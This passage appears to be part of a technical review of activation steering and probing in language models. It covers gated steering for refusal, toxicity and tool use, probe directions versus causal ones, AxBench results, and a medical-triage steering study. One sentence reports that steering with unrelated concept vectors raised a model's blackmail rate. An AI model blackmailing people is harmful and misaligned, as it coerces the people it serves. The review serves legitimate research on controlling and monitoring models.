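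refusal rate = f × (constant rate) + (1 − f) × (unsteered rate)

For Hermes 2 Pro to refuse 83.3 per cent of harmful prompts, f would have to be 0.81. The model would then refuse about 75 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 2.4 per cent under CAST, so the condition vector is far better than chance at selecting which prompts to steer.

A text classifier would be a much harder baseline to beat. The harmful prompts ask for things like insults, and the harmless ones are everyday instructions, so vocabulary alone may separate most of them. A system with such a classifier could even return a standard refusal instead of steering.

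This comparison also tests constant steering at only one strength. Weaker steering might make the model refuse mainly harmful prompts even without a gate, because those prompts start closer to a refusal. CAST was compared with prompting only on a different task, in which a model had to answer questions on one subject and refuse all others. It beat a plain instruction to do this in most categories. The only side effect measured in all these experiments is wrongful refusal, not any loss of general ability.

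Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, use a gate that can reverse the push as well as switch it off. Their task is to get a model to call a tool, such as a calculator or web search, when and only when it needs one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe at layer 18 separated requests that needed a tool from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.9996. Yet the model called a tool for only 11.5 per cent of the requests that needed one. With p as the probe's score and τ as a threshold between 0.5 and 1, the gate is

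g = +1 if p > τ, −1 if p < 1 − τ, and 0 otherwise

The program adds the vector once, before the model starts to write. The vector combines a general "use a tool" direction with one for the type of task, which a second small classifier picks.

| Condition | Calls when a tool is needed (%) | Calls when none is needed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.5 | 14.6 |
| Steering without the gate | 36.5 | 50.0 |
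| Steering with the gate | 35.4 | 5.2 |
| Random direction | 10.4 | 8.3 |

These rates are consistent with a test set of 96 requests of each kind, in which case the gate cut unnecessary calls from 48 to 5 and lost one useful call. A random on-off gate would score between the first two rows, so it could not have brought unnecessary calls below 14.6 per cent. But the ungated run used only one strength, the same as the gated version. Steering also made the calls themselves worse, reducing the share that named a permitted tool from 96 to 74 per cent. Wang and colleagues did not test unrelated abilities.

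They did compare their method with prompting and fine-tuning. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised useful calls to 20.8 per cent and unnecessary ones to 27.1 per cent. The best fine-tuned model made more useful calls (58.3 per cent) than the steered one, but it also made unnecessary calls 45.8 per cent of the time.

Steering is the weak part of this system, because it produced a tool call for only about a third of the requests that needed one. If the probe recognises nearly all of these requests, the program could write the opening marker of the tool call itself, much as Sun and colleagues had a probe choose the opening sentence.

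### Comparing gates at equal side effects

A comparison at one strength can mislead, because a gate reduces the total amount of steering and a weaker constant push does that too. The remedy is a *trade-off curve*. The experimenter runs each method at many strengths and plots the unwanted behaviour against the side effects. For a fixed limit B on side effects, the score of a method is

best(B) = lowest toxicity over all α whose side effects stay within B

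and the gate's contribution is best(B) for constant steering minus best(B) for gated steering.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, make this comparison for DSAS. Their gate is a logistic regression at each steered layer, and its output scales whatever change T an existing steering method would make:

h′ = (1 − g(h))·h + g(h)·T(h)

If T adds a vector αv, this reduces to the general formula. The researchers fitted the gate to 32 toxic and 32 ordinary sentences, using each sentence's average activation because individual tokens were not labelled. They prompted three models with text designed to draw out toxic replies. They measured side effects by perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives the lowest percentage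 of toxic replies achieved with perplexity at most 5 per cent higher and MMLU accuracy at most 3 per cent lower than in the unsteered model. CAA adds the average difference between non-toxic and toxic activations, ITI is the method of Li and colleagues, and LinEAS learns a rescaling and a shift for each number in the activation.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
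| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA, constant / with DSAS | 13.7 / 8.6 | 4.5 / 3.5 | 14.2 / 9.8 |
| ITI, constant / with DSAS | 16.5 / 11.8 | 7.0 / 3.2 | 18.8 / 13.8 |
| LinEAS, constant / with DSAS | 9.8 / 4.0 | 6.5 / 2.3 | 15.6 / 12.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

Gating helped in all nine pairs, by 1.0 to 5.8 points. This is good evidence that gating can beat constant steering, even when constant steering is set to its best strength.

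CAST did worse on Gemma than every method that steers all the time. Its gate applies either full steering or none, so stronger steering doesn't help when the gate misses a toxic prompt. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tried to find the best condition for triggering CAST, but it only reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 70 to 73 per cent. A gate that always fires would score 67 per cent on equal numbers of toxic and ordinary texts.

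They also tested what happens when the gate learns nothing useful, by adding increasing amounts of noise to the training activations for CAA on the smaller Qwen model. The gate's output approached 0.5 everywhere, and the trade-off curve moved back to that of constant steering. So the improvement depends on what the gate has learned. This is a weaker test than using a random gate, because steering every token at half strength differs from steering random tokens at full strength.

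### Gating single dimensions

When a gate opens, CAST and DSAS push every number in the activation, including those that carry no information about toxicity and those that already look non-toxic. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two filters to avoid this:

h′ = h + α·g(h)·(m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and each m is a list of zeros and ones. The fixed filter m_sep keeps a dimension only if its values reliably separate toxic from non-toxic examples. With 700 examples of each kind, this requires an AUROC below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

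The other filter, m_post, changes at every token. It models each dimension's values with one bell curve for toxic text and another for non-toxic text, and steers the dimension only if its current value is more likely under the toxic curve. If the curves are equally wide, it steers only the dimensions whose values are closer to the toxic average than to the non-toxic average. This prevents steering from pushing the other dimensions further than necessary.

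The tests used the same limits on perplexity and MMLU as above, with MMLU scored by the probability the model gave the correct option. One task was to reduce toxicity, and the other was to stop the model from mentioning a concept such as "baby" or "church". Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Toxic, Gemma-3 4B (%) | Toxic, Qwen-3 1.7B (%) | Concept left, Gemma-3 4B (%) | Concept left, Qwen-3 1.7B (%) |
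|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52 | 6.42 | 100 | 100 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14 | 2.12 | 49.5 | 61.4 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 | 68.0 | 66.4 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48 | 2.32 | 53.1 | 59.2 |

The best toxicity result was 24 toxic continuations out of 5,000 (0.48 per cent), compared with 176 for DSAS alone, but perplexity rose from 16.06 to 16.54 and the MMLU score fell from 0.586 to 0.569. Most of the gain came from m_post, which chooses dimensions from the current activation. It beat the fixed filter, which chooses them once in advance, in seven of the eight combinations of model, task and token gate.

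Fereidouni and colleagues report their comparison of the token gates with constant steering only as curves. On toxicity, both CAST and DSAS had lower perplexity than constant steering at the same toxicity. The MMLU results were more mixed. For Qwen-3, all methods scored about the same over most of the toxicity range, and in the concept task CAST scored lower than constant steering at high strengths.

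The experiments add the filters to CAST or DSAS, but never to constant steering. The filters may therefore provide most of the benefit, with the token gate adding little. Setting g = 1 in the formula and keeping both filters would test this.

### Damage that the curves leave out

These curves measure side effects on Wikipedia and MMLU, where a good toxicity gate rarely turns steering on. Stronger steering therefore barely affects either measure, even if it damages the replies that are steered. Since a garbled reply usually counts as non-toxic, a gated method could score well by producing nonsense whenever it steers.

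An example from Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues shows that gated steering can still produce incoherent text. They steered a model away from bananas rather than toxicity, to avoid printing toxic text. Constant ITI continued "Once upon a time" with computer code, while gated ITI told a story, as intended. But when the prompt was about a monkey that eats bananas, gated CAA continued with muddled text about a numbered text file. The other two gated methods stayed closer to food. Measuring the fluency of the steered replies would show how common such failures are.

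Wikipedia text and multiple-choice questions are also easy to tell apart from toxic prompts, so a gate that had only learned to recognise the style of web comments would do well on these curves. Harmless text that resembles the target, such as a news report that quotes an insult, would be a better test of side effects.

Siu and colleagues tested CAST's kind of gate more broadly. Their standard version of constant steering already excludes any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary prompts, which makes it a fairer baseline than constant steering at full strength. Gating improved the trade-off when the aim was to remove refusals or reduce hallucination, but did worse when the aim was to reduce bias. Side effects on other kinds of behaviour remained in all cases.

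### The missing text gate and one random gate

| Method | Constant steering | Uninformative gate | Other rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | One strength | None, but the published rates imply the result | A prompt; two safety-trained models |
| ASA | One strength | None, but the published rates imply the result | Prompts; fine-tuning; a random direction |
| DSAS | Full curve | Gate trained on noise, for one model | CAST and two other conditional methods |
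| GAPS | Full curve, without the filters | None | CAST; DSAS; simpler filters |

None of the four papers reports the same steering with a text classifier as the gate. They therefore show that selective steering helps, but not whether the gate has to use activations. A text classifier might well do better for toxicity. On 600 new comments, the DSAS gate was right 76 to 80 per cent of the time, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Text classifiers for toxicity are common, and DSAS and GAPS both used one to score their results. The probe's advantage is that it adds little delay, since DSAS slowed generation by only 2 to 6 per cent compared with constant steering.

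*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) found that using a probe to decide when to steer worked less well than steering at random points at a matched rate. The aim was to stop reasoning models from checking their work more than they need to. Adding a fixed vector at every paragraph break shortened Qwen3-1.7B's output on school mathematics problems by 45.8 per cent and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points across the model sizes tested, so some of the checks were necessary. Vitenko therefore trained a probe to predict, at each break, whether the model was about to start a check that would correct a wrong answer. The probe had an AUROC of 0.84.

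A gate can use this probe to leave the useful checks alone. The test compared it with a gate that skipped breaks at random, with both leaving about 28 per cent of breaks unsteered:

| Gate | Correct (%) | Text saved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 86.75 | 20.1 |
| Random | 87.75 | 29.5 |

The difference in accuracy is small, but the probe's gate also saved a third less text than the random gate. The probe likely detects mostly that a check of some kind is coming. It would then switch the steering off at the breaks where steering saves the most text, while the random gate mostly switches it off at breaks where no check was due.

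Vitenko's gate has a harder task than those in CAST and DSAS, because it has to separate useful checks from useless ones within the same solution, rather than harmful or toxic text from ordinary text. Computing the AUROC only over breaks where a check follows would show whether the probe can tell useful checks from useless ones.

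## Does pushing along a probe's direction change behaviour more than prompting or a random push?

A gate only determines when to push. Whether the push works depends on its direction, and a probe's weights are an obvious choice because the probe's score rises fastest along them. But those weights are trained to separate two classes, and the model's later layers may respond to a different direction.

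### Why a good classifier can point the wrong way

Suppose a model reads messages to a clinic, and its activation contains only two numbers, a and b. Later layers use only a, and the model recommends urgent care whenever a is above zero. The number b tracks whether a doctor wrote the message as a test case or a patient sent it. In the training data, doctors wrote the dangerous cases and patients sent the harmless ones, so both a and b differ between the two classes.

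| | a (drives the output) | b (ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| Average, dangerous messages | +1 | +0.1 |
| Average, harmless messages | −1 | −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 1 | 0.02 |
| AUROC on its own | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Weight in the best linear classifier | 2 | 500 |

If a and b follow bell curves and vary independently within each class, the best linear classifier weights each one by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance. The weights are 2 / 1² = 2 for a and 0.2 / 0.02² = 500 for b, so the probe's direction, scaled to length one, is about (0.004, 1).

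A push of length 3 along the probe's direction raises a by 0.012, so the model's recommendation almost never changes. A push of the same length along the difference between the class averages, (2, 0.2), raises a by nearly 3 and makes the model recommend urgent care for almost every harmless message. A random push could also have more effect than the probe's. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction of length one has a typical component of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, along any one axis. That is four times the probe's 0.004, although a random push lowers a as often as it raises it.

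Subtracting averages does not always solve the problem. If b's values were a hundred times larger, its class averages would differ by 20, and the difference vector would also point mostly along b.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that probes are generally drawn to directions like b, along which activations vary little. They study probes that predict a number by least squares, with a penalty λ on the sum of the squared weights. If the axes are chosen so that the activation's coordinates are uncorrelated, the weight on each axis is

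w = c / (s² + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between that coordinate and the target, s² is the coordinate's variance and n is the number of examples. A coordinate unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it in any finite sample, typically s·t/√n, where t is the target's standard deviation. Without a penalty, its weight is then about t/(s√n), which grows without limit as s shrinks. The penalty prevents this by keeping the divisor above λ/n.

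Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 names of people born between 1900 and 1999. The probes predicted the year of birth from the activation at the last token of the name. To test a direction, they replaced the activation's component along it in one person's run with the component from another person's run, then checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved to the other person's. For comparison, they also trained a direction on the results of such swaps, without requiring it to predict anything.

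| Direction | Error in predicting the year | Error after a swap | Angle to the direction trained on swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Probe with the best penalty | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

The model's error is also 13.7 with no swap, so the probe that fits the data best has no useful effect. Testing it on new names would have hinted at the problem, because its prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the penalised probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. But a test on new data does not always reveal this problem. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state random process, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out cases about ten times better than the penalised one, yet pushing along the unpenalised probe's direction barely changed the output.

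Increasing the penalty reduced the error after a swap up to a point, then raised it again. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by the effect of the intervention instead of by accuracy. They chose and scored λ on the same data, but picking from about a dozen values is unlikely to explain why the error fell by half.

The swap test is stricter than ordinary steering because it moves an activation only as far as activations naturally vary. Judging by the variances in the paper, the test moves activations about a thirteenth as far along the unpenalised direction as along the penalised one. The result shows that the model does not use natural variation along the unpenalised direction, but a much stronger push might still have had an effect. The theory also covers only probes that predict a number, whereas most probes used in practice are logistic.

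### Detection and steering scored separately

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, did allow strong pushes. They released this benchmark in January 2025 to compare methods of detecting and steering on the same 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The methods learned each concept from 144 examples. For detection, they had to recognise passages containing the concept. For steering, two Gemma 2 models answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to bring the concept into the answer. A language model rated the concept's presence (c), the answer's relevance to the instruction (r) and its fluency (f) from 0 to 2. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

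score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

This is zero if any of the ratings is zero, so a push that forces the concept in by wrecking the answer earns nothing. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions and scored the best one on the other half. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. These are averages over both models and two layers in each:

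| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction of greatest variance | 0.652 | 0.105 |
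| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the difference between averages detect concepts equally well, but the probe's steering score is less than half as high. We would expect this from the example with a and b, although Wu and colleagues did not test that explanation. The probe also steered no better than the direction of greatest variance, which is much worse at detection. They did not score a random direction, so it is unclear whether the probe's score of 0.098 is higher than a random push would get.

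A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. Choosing features by how well they detected a concept raised their AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. One reason, according to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), is that most features either respond to a concept in the text or make the model write about it, and only a few do both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering scores that Wu and colleagues had reported for autoencoders.

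### Can steering beat a prompt, or add to one?

On AxBench, prompting scored nine times as high as steering with the probe, and well above every other method of changing activations. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this result for autoencoders. They labelled autoencoder features by matching their activations to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. On several forums, steering with features chosen this way scored about as high as the published result for LoRA fine-tuning, but still below prompting. The new labels also improved prompting, perhaps because they were simpler.

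Jørgensen and Hansen remark that the prompting baseline can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. This objection matters when judging how well a method has located a concept inside the model, but not when the aim is to control the model, because anyone who can edit its activations can normally edit its prompt too.

Whether steering beats prompting also depends on the task. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering a Llama model scored 90.8 for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1, probably because a vector can strengthen a general tendency but supplies few of the facts needed to imitate a particular person.

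Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, built a steering method that does beat prompting on AxBench. They first measured what a prompt does to activations, by running the same response with and without the instruction and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained a vector v together with a small probe that sets its strength at each token:

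h′ = h + α·max(0, w·h + b)·v

The best version uses a probe to set the steering strength at every layer and is trained to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. It scored 0.871 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 1.120 on the 9-billion one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. Vectors trained the same way but added at constant strength scored 0.783 and 1.053. Setting the strength with a probe therefore seems to account for much of the lead over prompting, although the two methods' vectors also differ.

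The direction here was trained on the result it was meant to produce, so this is not evidence that an ordinary probe's weights make a good steering vector. Steering also had advantages in the comparison, because it learned from 72 examples per concept and had its strength tuned, while prompting used a single instruction with no examples. A prompt with worked examples, chosen from several candidates, would be a fairer baseline. On the smaller model, the steered answers were noticeably less relevant to the question.

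For incremental control, whether adding steering to a prompt improves results matters more than whether steering alone beats the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this with IFEval, where the model must follow formatting instructions that a script can check. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed, with steering at a single layer.

| Policy | Phi-3-mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
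|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Vector with strength set by probe, no prompt | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Prompt and constant vector | 78.9 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 91.5 |
| Prompt and vector with strength set by probe | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

Adding the probe-scaled vector to the prompt gained 7 to 24 points, but it lowered a language model's rating of the text's coherence by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100. Heyman and Vandeputte added each of seven steering methods to the prompt on each of the four models, and in 27 of the 28 combinations the model followed more instructions than with the prompt alone. This is the best evidence here that steering can add to prompting. Li and colleagues also found a gain, though a smaller one, when they added steering to worked examples.

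The probe's share of the gain is harder to judge. The method in the last row beats the constant vector by 2 to 11 points, but both vectors had a fixed strength of 1. Without a prompt, the constant vector had no effect on two of the models, so it may have been too weak. A more strongly worded prompt, or a retry whenever the script finds a mistake, could also fix some of the same failures.

An attacker's text can override a prompt, and these benchmarks don't test for that. Steering may well hold up better, but that needs a test with hostile users. *One Token Can Be Enough* (October 2026), a paper on steering, still describes prompting as a strong baseline for putting a given concept into an answer, often with a better trade-off between control and quality.

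### Steering a triage model towards the right answer

*Interpretability without actionability* tested whether steering could make language models notice more emergencies in medical triage. The researchers used 400 short cases, 200 written by a doctor and 200 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme. Doctors judged 144 of them to be hazards. The models answered in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

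By this measure, Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, yet a linear probe on its layer 23 activations distinguished hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The second model, Steerling-8B, detected 51 hazards. It passes its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts that a user can set by hand.

The study has four arms. In Steerling, the researchers overrode the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they set 20 autoencoder features to their average level in detected hazards. The other two arms added a vector to Qwen's activation at the last token, at layer 22 or 23. In both, the vector was the average activation for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones, scaled to length one.

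| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Random features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Vector at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
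| Vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Vector at layer 23, strength 5 | – | – | +10 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |
| Vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

The concept results cover only the cases the doctor wrote. The researchers conclude that the model's internal knowledge exceeds its behaviour by 53 points, and that the failure to close this gap suggests "fundamental limitations" of steering. The results do not support such a broad conclusion.

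Chance probably explains most of the results in the concept arm. Almost all of Steerling's concepts are close to zero, so setting random ones to zero barely changes them. Yet 55 of the 132 answers changed between detected and missed. The researchers had sampled the baseline answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token. If a second sample were unrelated to the first, and the model again detected 36 per cent of the hazards, about 30 answers would change in each direction. With random concepts set to zero, 26 changed in one direction and 29 in the other. A second run with no intervention would have shown how much of the effect came from resampling.

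In the autoencoder arm, by contrast, no answers changed, even at double strength. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. It is hard to see why they would compensate so completely, even for random features, and answers would also stay the same if the edit never reached those layers. Comparing the next layer's activations with and without the edit would show which explanation is right.

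The two vector arms are more encouraging. At strength 5, the layer-23 vector gained 10 cases while a random direction lost 6, so the direction seems to matter. The best result came at strength 10, but the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction there. One random direction per strength is also weak evidence, since random directions differ in their effects. A better test would use a few dozen random directions, all of the same length and added at the same place. It would also include directions for unrelated concepts, which Fomin and colleagues found could raise a model's blackmail rate.

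The two vector arms provide little evidence about the probe, because neither pushed along the probe's weights. The probe separates hazards from benign cases, while the vector separates hazards that the model detected from those it missed. At layer 23, the cosine similarity between the vector and the hazard direction was only 0.50. The paper also describes no separate test cases, so the vectors were apparently tested on the same hazards used to define them. It doesn't report how many new false alarms occurred among the 256 benign cases, so a push that made Qwen recommend a doctor in every case would score well in this table.

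The 53-point gap is the probe's AUROC (98.2 per cent) minus the model's sensitivity, the share of hazards it detected (45.1 per cent). These are different quantities, but a proper comparison gives a similar result. In cross-validation, the probe classified 96.25 per cent of cases correctly, which is 15 errors in 400. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it detected 129 of 144, or 90 per cent, so the gap in sensitivity is at least 44 points. The probe raised at most 15 false alarms, while the model raised 40.

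How the program scored Qwen's answers matters more. Qwen often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider" where the program looked for "call your doctor". A refined version of the program raised the baseline sensitivity from 45.1 to 72.9 per cent, so about half of the 79 hazards counted as missed had not been missed. The minimum gap in sensitivity then falls to 17 points. The researchers argue that the comparison is fair because the same program scored the steered answers. But the vector came from the difference between answers counted as detecting a hazard and answers counted as missing one, and part of that difference was phrasing. In some of the 19 corrections, Qwen may have given the same advice in different words.

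The probe's accuracy may also have more to do with where the cases came from than with danger. The doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 benign cases. A rule that flagged every case written by the doctor would have an AUROC of

(1 + 132/144 − 68/256) / 2 ≈ 0.83

without assessing any danger. The probe already scored 0.96 at the earliest layer tested, so differences in wording may explain much of its success. Scoring it separately on the doctor's cases and the patients' messages would help to separate the two explanations.

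The study included a prompt that told Steerling to watch for drug interactions, suicidal thoughts and other signs of urgency. The paper plots how many missed hazards the prompt corrected, but gives no number in the text and does not report how many correct detections were lost. Qwen, which produced the best steering result, received no such prompt. The study therefore cannot show whether steering is better or worse than asking the model to be careful.

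The researchers also suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends cases to a person. If the probe's accuracy held up within each source of cases, the monitor would find far more of the hazards than any of the pushes did.

### Does the behaviour depend on the direction?

Pushing along a direction can show that the direction can change behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it, because a strong enough push in many directions will change something. To test for reliance, an experimenter can remove the activation's component along the direction (an *ablation*), as Yuan and colleagues' steering formula does at α = 1, and see whether the behaviour persists. In the example with a and b, ablating the probe's direction removes b and leaves a almost untouched, so the model's recommendations stay the same. If an ablation reduces the behaviour, the experimenter still has to rule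 out general damage by also ablating random directions and measuring unrelated abilities.

Behaviour that survives an ablation is harder to interpret, because the model may carry the same information along another direction, or later layers may recover it from earlier tokens. Training a new probe after the ablation shows whether the information is still there. In the example, a new probe would use a and reach an AUROC of 0.92. Some methods therefore keep removing directions until no linear probe can recover the property. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on "amnesic probing", which erases a property in this way and checks whether the model's predictions change.

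### Did the push change the judgement or only the wording?

The triage study shows how easily a steering vector could change the form of an answer instead of its content. Swapping the answer labels can separate these effects. Suppose a model has to answer A if a message is urgent and B if it is not, and a push makes A more likely. The experimenter then applies the same push with the letters swapped, so that B means urgent. B should now become more likely if the push changed the model's judgement, whereas A should again become more likely if the push only favoured that letter.

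Most pushes will probably do some of both. Let D₁ be the change in the log-odds of A under the original coding, and D₂ the change in the log-odds of A after the swap. If the two effects simply add up, then

effect on the judgement = (D₁ − D₂) / 2

effect on the letter = (D₁ + D₂) / 2

For example, a push might raise the log-odds of A by 2.0 before the swap and by 1.2 after it. Its effect is then 0.4 on the judgement and 1.6 on the letter, so an experiment with only the original coding would have overstated the effect on the judgement by a factor of five.

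The direction has to stay fixed while the coding changes, because fitting a new vector to the swapped answers would only show that each coding has a vector that works. If there are no letters to swap, the experimenter can change the form of the question. In the birth-year experiment, for example, the model could complete a sentence about the person's age in 1990. Pushing toward a later birth year should then lower the predicted age. If the predicted digit went up instead, the direction would be changing which digit the model writes rather than the date.

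### Intervening without a probe

Khorasani and colleagues change activations without training a probe at all. Their method needs two possible next tokens, such as "is" and "are" after "The key". It calculates how the gap between the two tokens' scores depends on the activation, and moves the activation in the direction that widens the gap fastest:

h′ = h + α·g, where g is the gradient of (score of "are" − score of "is")

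The program can repeat this step several times. Khorasani and colleagues measured whether the intended grammatical property changed and whether unrelated properties stayed the same, and combined the two into one reliability score. On two grammar benchmarks, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M, their method scored higher than earlier methods, including probe-based ones.

The gradient also gives a quick way to check a probe's direction before generating any text. A small push of length ε along a direction changes the gap between the scores by about

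ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between that direction and g. No push of the same length can do better than ε‖g‖, so cos θ is the share of the possible effect that the direction achieves. For the probe in the example with a and b, that share is 0.004. For a random direction in d dimensions, it is typically about 1/√d, with either sign. A probe whose cosine is no larger than that is unlikely to steer the next token better than a random push of the same length.

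The check applies only to small pushes and to one choice of token, so a direction could pass it and still fail over a long answer. The method has a similar limit, because researchers must specify which tokens to promote. This works for grammar, but no single token makes an answer honest or a diagnosis correct. At the last layer, the method does little more than raise the score of one word and lower that of another. If the letters in the triage example were swapped, it would still promote A, even though A would then stand for a different option.

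## At which layer and token position should a model be read and changed?

A change to the activations at an early layer passes through much more of the model's computation than a change near the end. It may alter the model's answer, or it may fade before it reaches the output. An experimenter therefore has to choose where to read activations and where to change them, but trying many layers and token positions can turn up one that looks good by luck.

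### What a change can still affect

Each layer adds to the residual stream in two steps, which *One Token Can Be Enough* writes roughly as follows for the activation h at token i:

h̃ = h + attention(activations of tokens 1 to i)

h(next layer) = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

A probe can read the residual stream, the output of the attention step (or of one head), or the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The residual stream carries everything added so far, while the attention and MLP outputs carry only what that layer contributes. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes the residual stream as the most common place to steer, because it is accessible throughout the model. However, a change there affects many later computations at once.

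These sites are more similar for steering than their names suggest. Adding a fixed vector to the MLP's output gives the same sum as adding it to the residual stream at the end of that layer. Adding it to the attention output differs only in that the same layer's MLP also receives it. Some models rescale these outputs before adding them to the residual stream, which changes how much the vector shifts it. If steering works better at one site, the cause may therefore be the vector rather than the site, since a probe fitted at each site supplies a different direction.

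A change at one token reaches later tokens through attention. From each activation, a layer computes a *key*, which determines how strongly later tokens attend to this one, and a *value*, which is the information they receive from it. In a model with L layers, a change after layer l alters that token's keys and values in the remaining L − l layers. A change after the last layer can therefore only affect the choice of the next token. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that a vector trained for the penultimate layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B also largely bypassed attention, even though one layer remained, and worked through the final MLP and the output probabilities.

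The token position matters as much as the layer:

| Position | What a probe can use | What a change can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The prompt, before any answer exists | The first word directly, and later words through attention and the text |
| Every generated token | The prompt and the answer so far | Every later word, with a new push at each step |
| Average over a passage | The whole passage, once it is complete | Nothing, because no single activation holds the average |

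Averaging also dilutes brief signals. If only 5 of 500 tokens reveal a lie, they supply 1 per cent of the average.

*One Token Can Be Enough* compares steering at every generated token with steering that starts at the last prompt token and stops after one or five tokens. Across four models and five tasks, the short version often kept much of the effect and did less damage to general ability. It could even change the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning. A single push has to be stronger to match many weak ones. For one attention head, the paper estimates the strength needed as

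β = λ × (attention on all steered tokens) / (attention on the one token)

where λ is the strength of the repeated push. If the steered tokens together receive 40 per cent of the attention and the last prompt token receives 5 per cent, the single push has to be eight times as strong.

### Reading and writing peak at different layers

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured both operations at ten depths in three models. To steer, they added the difference between the class averages, at a strength that caused a fixed amount of change on neutral text. These are some of the results for the 32-layer LLaMA-3.1-8B:

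| Layer | Truthfulness, AUROC | Truthfulness, steering effect | Sentiment, AUROC | Sentiment, steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

The two steering effects have different units, so they can only be compared within a column. A probe reads truthfulness almost as well at layer 28 as at layer 10, but steering at layer 28 has about a fortieth of the effect. A tight limit on side effects is unlikely to be the reason, because the limit was much looser at layer 28 than at the lowest layer tested. Sentiment behaves differently, probably because the experiment scored it by the odds of positive over negative words, which steering at a late layer can raise directly.

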